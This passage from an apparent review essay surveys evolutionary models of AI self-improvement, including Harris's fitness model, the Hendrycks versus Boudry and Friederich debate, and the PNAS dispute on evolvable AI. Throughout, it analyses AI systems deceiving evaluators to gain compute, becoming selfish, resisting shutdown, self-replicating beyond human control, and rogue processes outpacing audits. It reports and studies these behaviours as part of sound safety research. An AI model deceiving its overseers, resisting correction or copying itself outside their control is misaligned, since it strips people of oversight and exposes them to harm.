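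This guarantee is weak, since with η = 0.1 and f* = 2 the floor is only 0.2. The floor has the same form as the replacement rate in Bull and colleagues' model, with η in place of the fraction of exact copies. As in that model, each generation may lose everything except that fraction.

Mean fitness may also never settle. In a version of Harris's example with η = 0.5, a main line of programs has fitness 1 forever. Half of each of these programs' successors continue the line, and the fitness of the other half alternates between 0 and 0.5 from one generation to the next. Programs with fitness 0.5 pass it on to half of their successors, and the rest get 0. Mean fitness ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.625. The geometric mean of these is 0.5, exactly the floor, although programs with fitness 1 are always present.

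Harris's second condition, η-locking, is stronger. Every program must have a probability of at least η of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. The loss now occurs only once. If a program has fitness 2 and η is 0.1, the locked copies start with a tenth of its successors' compute but then double every generation. To satisfy this condition, a developer would have to keep running the old versions and let them gain compute, since an archived file produces no descendants.

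If fitness also has an upper bound, Harris proves that mean fitness converges to f* and that almost all compute eventually goes to programs whose fitness is close to it. To illustrate the proof, suppose f* is 2, η is 0.1, and the chosen level is just below the maximum, such as 1.9. One group contains all locked copies with fitness above 1.9, and a second group contains every other program.

Programs in the second group with fitness of 1.9 or less can multiply their compute by at most 1.9 per generation. The group may also contain unlocked programs with fitness up to 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies that belong to the first group, so their compute within the second group is multiplied by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The second group's total compute therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation.

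Since programs can get arbitrarily close to a fitness of 2, one of them must exceed 1.9. Suppose it has 1.95. Its locked copies multiply by 1.95 every generation, so programs above 1.9 outgrow the rest, and their share approaches 100%. The same argument works for any other level below 2, so mean fitness must approach 2.

The theorem describes the long run and gives no bound on how long the process takes. A program with fitness 1.95 gains 2.6% per generation on one with fitness 1.9, so the ratio between the groups takes about 27 generations to double, and the fitter program has to appear first. Locked copies eventually get almost all the compute, so in the limit nearly every program in the population has stopped redesigning itself.

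The upper bound on fitness is essential. Without one, a new program may be so much fitter than everything before it that all older locked copies together become negligible. For example, such a program might appear in every generation, with 10% of its successors being locked copies, 1% the next breakthrough, and 89% programs that don't work at all. Mean fitness would then grow without limit while close to 89% of the population was useless at any given time. Harris shows that with locking and unbounded fitness the mean must reach arbitrarily high values, but he doesn't know whether it can keep dropping back to low ones. Finite compute presumably sets some bound in practice, but if that bound is far above present levels, a population could behave for a long time as if there were none.

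### When deception adds to fitness

High fitness is good for people only if the programs that receive more compute are also more useful. Harris treats a program's usefulness as partly random, with an average that depends on its fitness. If that average is a continuous function of fitness and stays within finite limits, then under locking and bounded fitness the population's expected usefulness converges to the average at f*. The finite limits exclude the case where a single faulty program could cause a catastrophe of unlimited size. In that case, expected usefulness could remain terrible even as the share of faulty programs shrank towards zero.

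A worse problem arises when people allocate compute according to their impression of a program. Harris models fitness as the sum of genuine capability and success at deceiving the evaluators. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. The highest possible fitness is then 13, which a program reaches only when both are at their maximum. Under locking and bounded fitness, mean fitness converges to the maximum, so average capability must converge to 10 and average deception to 3, whether or not anyone intends it. Harris suggests that objective tests without human judgement would remove this pressure, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

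The result depends on capability and deception being independent in two ways. Their contributions to fitness add up, and they evolve separately, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. Any level of capability can then occur with any level of deception. This would no longer be true if deception used up resources that a program needed for real work. If each unit of fitness from deception removed two units from capability, the fittest programs would have a total of 10 and no deception. If it removed only half a unit, the fittest programs would have 3 from deception and 8.5 from capability, and people would get more deception and less capable programs than in the first case.

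The theorem can't show which case applies, so that has to be settled empirically. An agent may need very little compute to write a persuasive but false summary of its work, which suggests that deception takes few resources. But evaluators who catch a deception may stop funding the program, in which case the benefit of deception would depend on the evaluators' skill and would not be a fixed addition to fitness.

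### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to rival lineages. They don't change how they design successors when the population changes, and people and AI systems don't adapt to one another's behaviour. A locked copy's fitness also never changes. In reality, an old coding agent may become less useful as programming languages, tasks and competitors change, and people would then give it less compute.

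The tree also rules out recombination, the mixing of parts from different lineages. This omission is serious for software because programmers routinely copy good components from one project to another. In Harris's example with ever smaller steps, a bad first redesign permanently limits a lineage to a fitness of 1. If its descendants could borrow the better component from another branch, that limit and the process of elimination would both disappear. Harris also leaves out merged codebases and the partial reuse of earlier systems, because they too would give a program several parents.

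Chance plays a smaller role in the model than it would in a real laboratory. The equations track expected amounts of compute, which can be divided into any fraction, so a locked copy with a probability of 1% always receives a 1% share. A company that runs 20 agents might go many generations without producing such a copy, or might lose the only one it has. The problem is worse with a single line of successors, because compute can't move to another lineage.

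### Does Eigen's limit apply to self-improvement?

*The Singularity Has an Eigen Limit*, an essay submitted to the discussion site LessWrong, argues informally for a more pessimistic conclusion than Harris's. It claims that recursive self-improvement can continue only while each update corrects more errors than it introduces. The essay compares an AI that trains on its own output to a genome beyond Eigen's threshold, where errors accumulate faster than selection removes them. It claims that whether a loop improves or collapses depends on "exogeneity", the degree to which the signal that guides the updates comes from outside the system's influence.

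The essay's main contrast is between two systems that learn from data they generate. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, improved by playing against itself, but the rules of the game determined who won. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models without checking it against anything external. The output became less varied, and the models could degenerate within a few generations.

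Eigen's formula doesn't apply here, as the essay acknowledges, because a neural network has no fixed error rate per site and a computer can copy a file of weights without errors. Harris's locking condition relies on this error-free copying. Once a good version exists, its copies multiply at their full fitness, whereas in Eigen's model the best genotype loses a fraction of its offspring to errors in every generation. A population of programs with locking and an accurate measure of fitness therefore has no limit like Eigen's.

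The informal argument still has some force when the condition about accurate measurement fails. If a system misjudges one of its own changes, perfect copying preserves the mistake. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) formalises a version of this idea using the signal-to-noise ratio of the verifier, the component that judges a system's output. A higher ratio allows larger updates without instability. The paper also derives a limit on long-run improvement when a system optimises a substitute for its real objective, because the two become less closely related as optimisation continues.

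*The Singularity Has an Eigen Limit* also applies the survival of the flattest to AI, suggesting that a loop of self-improvement may favour models that keep behaving the same way despite disturbances of all kinds, including people's attempts to correct them. The essay calls this its most speculative claim and offers no experiment. The biological effect needs a high rate of harmful changes to inherited designs, which a developer can avoid by keeping exact copies of good versions. The idea is more plausible for a system that retrains itself continually and has no fixed version to return to.

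Error rates can evolve, which is another reason not to treat them as a fixed barrier. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), each of 1,000 small neural networks had a 100-bit genotype that encoded its architecture and training settings. Each network had to learn to copy its genotype and to recognise handwritten digits, and how well it recognised digits determined how many offspring it had. Copying errors became mutations in the next generation, and offspring whose code didn't run died.

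At first, the networks made an average of 2 to 7 errors per copy. After 6,000 generations, the rate had fallen to 0.04. Accurate copiers had more offspring that worked, so selection favoured them even though no rule directly rewarded accurate copying. Some successful mutations shifted training effort from recognising digits to copying. They reduced errors by 1.8% to 13% and lowered fertility by less than 0.1%. But a mutation in generation 805 raised one network's accuracy on digits from 0.93 to 0.96 while increasing its errors from under 0.02 to 5.5 per copy.

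These networks copied short descriptions of themselves and inherited no weights, which is very different from an AI designing a better one. An AI may need something like a minimum level of ability to do that, but this is still a hypothesis. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most autonomous self-improvement loops soon level off. It draws on John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. The paper suggests by analogy that language models might have a similar threshold, but doesn't claim to have measured one.

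*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a different kind of threshold, a "reproduction number" for research progress. Self-improvement amplifies itself when one gain in AI research ability produces enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain. A lineage below this threshold could slow down even if it preserved every improvement.

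## Would selection among AI systems favour selfish ones?

In Harris's model, deception spreads only if it gets a program more compute. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had made a broader prediction three years earlier in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that competition would favour AI systems that promote their own spread at people's expense, even if no developer wanted to build them.

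### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has two premises. First, natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures that might otherwise decide which systems survive. Second, natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

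Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require a motive. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that do it leave more offspring. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly by this definition too.

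Hendrycks supports the first premise by going through Lewontin's three conditions. He expects many different AI systems rather than one, since armies, companies and private users need different things. He also expects each generation to resemble the last, because developers reuse what worked, and some systems to spread faster than others, for reasons that may have little to do with how useful they are.

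A company might use two AI systems, one that it can switch off at any time and another so deeply embedded in daily operations that removing it would stop work for a week. The company is more likely to keep the second, and later versions will then descend from it. Weak rules can also help a system spread. An agent whose owner says "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose owner forbids breaking the law, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better. It wouldn't be enough for some developers to build unselfish systems, because others would build systems that outcompete the unselfish ones.

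His evidence that competition already erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero's self-play made it stronger and more versatile, but much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This is good evidence that developers will give up one safety property, transparency, for better performance, but not that AI systems have become more selfish, since a model nobody understands may still be docile.

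### Why altruism might not extend to people

Altruism is also common in nature. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks therefore asks whether each of the main mechanisms that sustain such behaviour would lead AI systems to help people.

One mechanism is reciprocity, which makes helping worthwhile if the recipient is likely to return the favour, or if a reputation for helping attracts help from others. People and AI systems can now do a lot for each other. But Hendrycks thinks that once AI systems are far more capable than people, they will gain little from cooperating with us, much as we gain little from cooperating with ravens.

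Kin selection favours help between relatives, because a relative is likely to carry the same genes. According to a rule by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper,

where benefit and cost are numbers of offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring so that its sibling can have three more will therefore spread, because 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1. (Hendrycks's paper gives the inequality the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.) The relatedness between a person and an AI system is effectively zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough. Between two identical copies of a model it is 1, so any help worth more than it costs would spread. If kin selection acts on AI systems at all, it should make them loyal to one another.

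Group selection has a similar problem. Groups whose members cooperate may outcompete other groups, but this would protect people only if mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Group selection can also worsen conflict between groups, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops mercilessly.

Finally, a sufficiently intelligent system might work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks replies that this would keep us safe only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on them is good for people, and an AI system that knows them acts on them. For example, a system that concluded it should maximise the total pleasure in the world might decide to replace people with AI systems that enjoy themselves more efficiently.

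These arguments show that AI systems wouldn't help people for the reasons that wild animals help one another. But sheepdogs aren't related to their owners either, and they are docile because people chose which dogs could breed. Hendrycks discusses comparable methods for AI, including better training incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions that restrain selfish systems. He considers each method flawed but thinks a combination could work.

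### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the comparison with dogs central to their reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions are minimal, and populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways.

To describe these differences, they use Darwinian space, a framework that Godfrey-Smith developed in a 2009 book. Its dimensions are properties that a population can have to varying degrees, such as how accurately its members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in design, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals are close to the paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves but have no source of variation.

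Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the paradigm case on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Changes whose effects engineers can partly predict |
| Size of each step | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many lineages, because developers borrow from one another |
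| Selection | Blind | Guided by people's criteria |

The last dimension matters most to them. Even if all variation were random, an intelligent selector could decide which traits spread. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection will act on AI systems, but his examples of selfishness come from blind selection, which is only one kind of selection that definition covers.

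This objection is strong against the inference from Lewontin's conditions alone, but weaker against Hendrycks's first premise, that competition will take the choice away from people. Darwin recognised an intermediate case, which he called unconscious selection, where people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. The company that keeps the AI system it can't easily remove is doing something similar. Its managers are intelligent and have reasons for their decision, but they aren't trying to breed systems that are hard to switch off.

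### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

Domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. An army could breed them to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight. But many breeders want gentle dogs and kill or sterilise aggressive ones, which produces the opposite of selfishness. If developers and customers likewise reject AI systems that deceive them or seek power, those traits will reduce fitness.

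Whether this works depends on how often people notice the trait and what they do about it. Suppose one version of an agent always follows the rules, and another breaks them when it pays, which earns it 5% more compute per generation. If people catch and delete a fraction q of the second version's copies in each generation, its fitness relative to the first is

1.05 × (1 − q).

The rule-breaking version spreads if people catch fewer than about 4.8% of its copies. If the two versions start with equal shares and people catch 2%, the rule-breaking version will have 64% of the compute after 20 generations. If they catch 10%, it will have 24%. With a weaker penalty that only cuts the compute of each caught copy by a fifth, people have to catch about 24% of copies to stop the version from spreading.

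Boudry and Friederich argue that competition can make people stricter about safety. Airlines compete for passengers who care about it, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. But a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that breaks a rule may benefit its owner and harm someone else. The owner then has little reason to get rid of it. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition improves safety only where customers, regulators or courts penalise danger.

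They also discuss two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its developers don't understand how it works internally. They reply that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of tests, and that farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing about DNA. Because of that ignorance, new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. This lack of understanding can therefore lead to dangerous accidents, but in their view it doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

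### Could deception defeat the breeder?

One objection is that an AI system, unlike a dog bred by its owner, might understand how people choose between models and hide any trait that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it needs to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

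Harris's result on deception is part of a reason to think selection could favour selfish systems, since it doesn't require any program to start with selfish aims. The designers might not notice the deception, because the most successful deceptions are the ones they miss. But Harris's model covers only how programs appear to their evaluators, so it doesn't show that deceptive programs would also seek power or resist being switched off.

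### When AI goes feral

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that without domestication, AI systems would behave like wild animals if they copied themselves unsupervised, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They would strive to survive and resist attempts to switch them off. A reckless group might set up such a contest on purpose, or an error might release a system.

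Experience with animals and plants suggests that such an escape is possible but often difficult. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, notes that many have done so even though domestication can leave an organism less able to thrive there. A small AI model that runs on an ordinary computer depends much less on its keepers than a large one that runs only on specialised chips in a guarded data centre.

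Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems outside human control wouldn't necessarily evolve blindly. A highly intelligent system would probably plan its own improvements, and they see no reason why it would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. This is plausible for one system that controls all its descendants. If several such systems competed, each could plan its own successors but not the whole population. A careful lineage might then lose compute to a careless one, just as the agent that checks its answers twice loses chip-hours.

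### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, warns about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, treats these as equivalent to his own "domesticated" and "feral", so the two sides agree on which distinction matters most.

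They draw different conclusions from some of the same facts. In animals, offspring don't inherit what their parents learn, just as a blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles. An AI system can pass on what it has learned. It could also improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations, according to an account of the paper by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Borrowing code could speed up improvement further. Stuff South Africa compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from neighbours rather than parents. A language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

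Müller and colleagues treat these abilities as reasons to expect faster and more dangerous evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that large designed changes and tangled lines of descent make a process less Darwinian. Both views can be right. Bacteria that swap genes no longer have neat family trees, yet antibiotic resistance spreads quickly among them because selection favours any cell that carries the resistance gene. Similarly, a piece of code that helps AI systems spread could move between lineages and become common in all of them. Selection would still act on the code, even though the lineages would matter less.

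The PNAS paper's title also warns of a new "major transition", a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made prominent in 1995. It refers to rare changes in how life is organised or how it passes on information, such as the origins of chromosomes, complex cells and language. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such changes in nearly four billion years. Szathmáry fears that in a new transition, evolvable AI would replace or at least dominate humans.

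### The dispute in PNAS

Boudry thought the danger was real but further away than the paper suggested. He published his critique in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS published a condensed version in July as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. His main point was that current examples of AI evolution are cases of breeding, because although developers may use variation and selection to improve prompts or whole models, people choose the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage.

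Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and a limited number of tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. For example, if a system passes 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At a million uses a day, that would be about 300 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same in use as in the tests. Müller and colleagues added that more useful systems tend to be harder to control, which makes the problem worse.

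Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* by accepting that people will have to judge AI systems by their behaviour and that this is risky, but he points out that dog breeders always worked this way. However, a breeder sees most of what a dog does, and one bad dog can do only limited damage. A developer may deploy millions of copies of a model with the same rare fault. The comparison supports Boudry's view that breeding without understanding can produce docile animals, but it doesn't answer the concern about rare catastrophes.

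The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that a deceptive system could gain leverage over people, whether its deception evolved or came from training. It could use that leverage to expand its abilities, eventually including making copies of itself that vary and pass on their differences. Boudry replies that a language model shows only the appearance of deception. The false eyes on a moth's wings count as deception, even though the moth doesn't understand them, because the genes behind them spread by fooling predators. He claims that a deployed language model is different because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

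That claim is doubtful. If users prefer a model because it hides its mistakes, and its developer trains the successor on their ratings, the habit spreads because users reward it. Boudry says real deception requires this kind of feedback loop. He is more convincing when he says that such a habit doesn't amount to a desire for power. In his view, evolved animals have drives that persist across situations, while an AI system has narrow, task-dependent goals and sits idle until someone gives it a task. One reader commented that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period is growing quickly. Longer tasks make an agent's goals more persistent, but that isn't evidence that the goals would outlast the task.

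Both sides support restrictions on self-replicating AI, though for different reasons. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that governments should act on the worst case when some experts consider the collapse of society possible. They also mention experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, but concede that this ability didn't evolve. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because they could do great harm without wanting anything, as viruses do.

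### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Hendrycks imagines people and AI systems as separate populations, one of which may displace the other. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence could join them instead. The best-known precedent is the complex cell. More than a billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another, and the inner microbe's descendants became mitochondria. We and our mitochondria now depend on each other to survive.

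Such a merger would weaken the argument that selection favours selfish AI. If an AI system could spread only when its human partner did well, harming the partner would reduce the system's own fitness. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists AI's social influence, feedback loops between people and AI, and people's growing dependence on AI as early signs of a merger.

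But dependence alone wouldn't make people and AI a single unit of selection. Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes transitions that change how life stores and transmits information from those that also create a new unit of selection. People and AI would become such a unit only if they reproduced together, for example if parents passed on the contents of their AI devices to their children. At present, a company can copy a model a million times while its users have no children, so one can multiply without the other.

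Even if a merger did happen, people might not like the result. In past transitions, the parts often lost their autonomy, according to a release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Conflict can also continue after a merger, as when the abnormal mitochondria in *Neurospora* spread within a cell at the expense of the whole organism. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) separately asks what else a combination of human and AI would need in order to think as one individual.

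### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about words. Whether breeding counts as natural selection doesn't affect which AI systems people will keep, and whether a model "really" deceived someone doesn't matter to the person who acts on its false report. Biologists also disagree about what "domesticated" means. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) argues that domestic species arose from more varied relationships than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. "Major transition" is ambiguous too. If AI replaced people without joining them, it might change how information passes between generations, but it wouldn't create the new joint individual that Rainey and Hochberg have in mind.

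The factual disagreements concern what people notice, what they reject and how long they stay in control. Some possible observations would favour one side or the other:

| Question | Evidence for Hendrycks or Müller and colleagues | Evidence for Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| Do people reject harmful traits? | Versions that mislead users keep gaining compute after people discover the problem | Such versions quickly lose compute |
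| Do tests find serious faults? | More capable systems have more faults that appear only after release | Developers find most faults before release, even in more capable systems |
| Does selfishness build up? | Resistance to shutdown increases over many generations, though nobody trains for it | It appears only in isolated cases, and developers remove it |
| Who controls reproduction? | Copies survive, vary and multiply on compute that nobody assigned to them | People approve and can delete every lasting copy |

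A single incident wouldn't show whether selection favours selfish AI systems. An agent might break out of a test because of its instructions or a fault in its training, without having inherited the tendency from a more successful ancestor. To show that selection was responsible, researchers would need to follow several generations and compare how widely versions with and without the trait spread.

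Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more practical test of whether an AI system could evolve. They would check whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist, whether it can change them, whether something selects among the results, and whether it has access to outside resources such as cloud computing. Their example is Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. It can change itself and keep the changes, but that alone doesn't give it a population of competing descendants.

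## Does self-improvement change when an AI has no outside competitor?

Writers disagree about what would happen to an AI system with no outside competitor. Some expect it to keep improving because improvement still serves its goals, while others expect it to become wasteful or lose its original values. Its parts might still compete with each other, and errors, wear and distance might still remove bad designs. The system might also use its freedom from competition to change itself slowly and check each change.

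### One program at a time

The selection term of the Price equation depends on how a trait and fitness vary together across a population. Suppose a company runs one program, replaces it with a successor that the program designed, and repeats this indefinitely. The population always contains only one program, so it has no variation and the selection term is zero. If the program passes 60% of a set of tests and its successor passes 66%, the whole gain of 6 percentage points comes from design.

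In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) uses a tree without branches, where each AI has only one successor, to show that his model doesn't guarantee improvement. Fitness can take any values along this line, so it can rise by a tenth every generation, stay at 1 forever, or halve each time and approach zero. Harris concedes that it seems odd for an AI to design successors less capable than itself, but a temporarily worse design may be a necessary step towards a much better one.

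Without an outside competitor, a line with a fitness of 0.5 loses half its compute in each generation but still makes up the whole population, because no other line exists to replace it. Harris's locking condition doesn't help either, because a program with only one successor can leave a locked copy only by making that copy its successor, which ends the redesigning.

A single line can still improve reliably if a test rejects bad redesigns before they replace the current version. Suppose that ten of a program's next 20 redesigns would each raise its output by 10%, the other ten would each lower it by 12%, and the test never rejects a good one. Starting from an output of 100, the results are:

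| Bad redesigns rejected, out of ten | Output after all 20 proposals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 |
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 106 |
| 8 | 201 |
| 10 | 259 |

Even a poor test is enough to turn decline into growth. The program needs no outside rival to improve, though each test compares two candidate versions. If we counted the rejected candidates as members of the population, the selection term would include part of the improvement.

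A rival can affect both the pace and the direction of improvement. An agent that checks its answers twice would lose chip-hours to a faster version, but without a rival it can keep double-checking and become slower and more accurate. It can also keep a bloated tool that would have made it lose compute to a competitor. Without a rival, the direction of improvement depends on what the system's own test measures.

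### When the goal is already met

Boudry and Friederich separate the argument that selection would make AI systems seek power from the argument that power is useful for almost any goal, and they set the second aside. Removing every rival weakens only the selection argument, because Omohundro's argument from waste applies even to a system that is alone in the world. A system that aims to prove as many theorems as possible benefits from a faster proof method whether or not anyone else is proving theorems.

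Some goals can be fully met. For example, a system might have to keep a city's average journey below 30 minutes and already be keeping it at 27. A redesign that would cut the average to 25 adds nothing to the goal and might break something. If another system could take over the contract by offering 25 minutes, however, the first system would risk losing it by stopping at 27. A system without competitors can therefore stop improving sooner, although it may still have reason to improve its forecasts or add spare equipment to keep journeys below 30 minutes.

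Rivals also change how much risk is worth taking. In the earlier example based on Salib's argument, an agent could achieve 50 units of its goal by itself, or 100 units through a successor that kept the goal. Creating the successor was worthwhile only if the chance of it keeping the goal was above 50%. If a rival would reduce what the agent could achieve by itself to 10 units, any chance above 10% is enough. Without the rival, the agent has reason to refuse gambles with a chance between 10% and 50% that it would accept with a rival present.

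### What a singleton could protect

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what a society without rivals could do. He called such a society a singleton, meaning a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce. A singleton may contain billions of agents rather than a single line of successors, so selection can continue inside it.

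Bostrom worried that competition would eliminate what makes life worth living. In one of his scenarios, people live as "uploads", detailed software copies of human brains, and outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. These modules do their arithmetic, put their thoughts into words and make their personal decisions. Uploads that do these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced economy with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, people remain conscious, but the fittest workers are those who do only dull, repetitive work.

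He saw two possible remedies. A society could try to prevent such variants. Random copying errors would be easy to stop, because software can compare each copy with the original before running it. But learning, growth and new combinations of modules could still have unexpected results, and some people would choose the more competitive way of life from the start. The society could instead change the fitness function, for example by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidising minds that remain whole.

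A country with rivals couldn't keep up the second policy for long if it reduced growth. Suppose two powers start out equal, one growing by 5% a year and the other by 4.5% because it spends more on making life worthwhile. The second would have 38% of their combined wealth after a century and 8% after five centuries. In a singleton, the same policy would still make society poorer than it could have been, but no faster-growing power would displace it because, as Bostrom argued, there would be no higher level at which selection could act.

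Bostrom argued that a singleton could choose which ways of life succeed, but only if it controlled competition among its own members well enough to stop them from overthrowing its rules. He also warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Slack, efficiency and values

Beren Millidge took almost the opposite view in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, arguing that slack mostly produces drift. Slack is the freedom to depart from the most competitive behaviour without being eliminated. Millidge was replying to *Meditations on Moloch*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander argued that ruthless competition destroys everything people value, and that slack leaves room for something other than success. Millidge reasoned that there are many more ways to get worse than to get better, so random changes tend to reduce fitness, and they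 often lead to strange results that people wouldn't value either.

Millidge argues that competition created many of the values that Alexander wanted to protect. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who fight one another. Affection helps animals return favours, and anger makes them punish cheats. These mechanisms work best when agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember past encounters. A singleton has no equals to restrain it, so Millidge considers its initial alignment much more important than that of any one AI among many.

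This explains how cooperative values could have arisen, but not whether they would disappear without competition. People also preserve values by teaching them, and a system can store a written description of its goals. Competition can just as easily remove good values, as in Bostrom's two scenarios. The conditions Millidge lists may matter more than the amount of competition, since an agent much stronger than its competitors has little reason to cooperate.

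A lone AI system is more likely to correct inefficiency than a change in its goals. A system that wastes half its compute achieves less of its goal, so it has a reason to correct the waste once it notices. But if its goals change, the new version judges itself by the new goals and has no reason to restore the old ones.

Small errors in an AI system's goals could accumulate over repeated redesigns. Suppose a system divides its effort between two aims, and each redesign randomly shifts the division by one percentage point in either direction. The typical distance from the original division grows with the square root of the number of redesigns, reaching 10 points after 100 redesigns and 20 after 400. If the system compares each version only with its immediate predecessor, it finds a difference of just one point each time. It would detect the drift by comparing each version with the original,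 provided that it could still interpret the original division and still used it as the standard.

Drift of this kind depends on the number of changes rather than on time. A system that copies itself exactly can remain idle for a century without drifting. One that retrains itself every day could drift quickly even if it had many rivals, since rivals penalise only changes that reduce its resources.

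A post on Redwood Research's blog, co-written by Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, proposes that models drift out of alignment as people modify them, even if developers select for apparent alignment using fixed but unreliable measures. It compares selection pressure to the gas that keeps a pot warm, which eventually runs out. If this hypothesis is right, outside competition is a poor safeguard for values, because losing customers to a rival doesn't make the measures of alignment more reliable.

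### Can competition move inside the system?

A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that natural selection requires a population of agents competing for resources, so a single AI system would face no immediate pressure to adapt. Remmelt Ellen replied that the population could consist of the system's components. Like the tumours that Lewontin mentioned, viruses and self-copying stretches of DNA can spread within one human body. Pieces of code could likewise copy themselves, alone or together with the hardware that runs them.

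The commenter agreed that this could happen but suggested that an advanced AI might build something like an immune system to stop runaway copying. Ellen pointed out that animals have immune systems because animals with good ones survived, and doubted that the same process would produce one that protected people. The commenter answered that people would have to build it on purpose. It would also be difficult, because the defence would fail if a self-replicating part got past it even once.

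The system must check itself often compared with the speed at which its parts can multiply. Suppose a rogue process starts on one of a million processors and doubles every day, so that it would fill all of them in 20 days. A weekly audit that never misses a copy would delete all 128 copies at the end of the first week. But if each weekly audit deleted only 99% of the copies, the first would leave 1.28 on average, more than the process started with, and it would still fill every processor in about nine months. With daily audits, deleting just over half of the copies each time would be enough to stop it.

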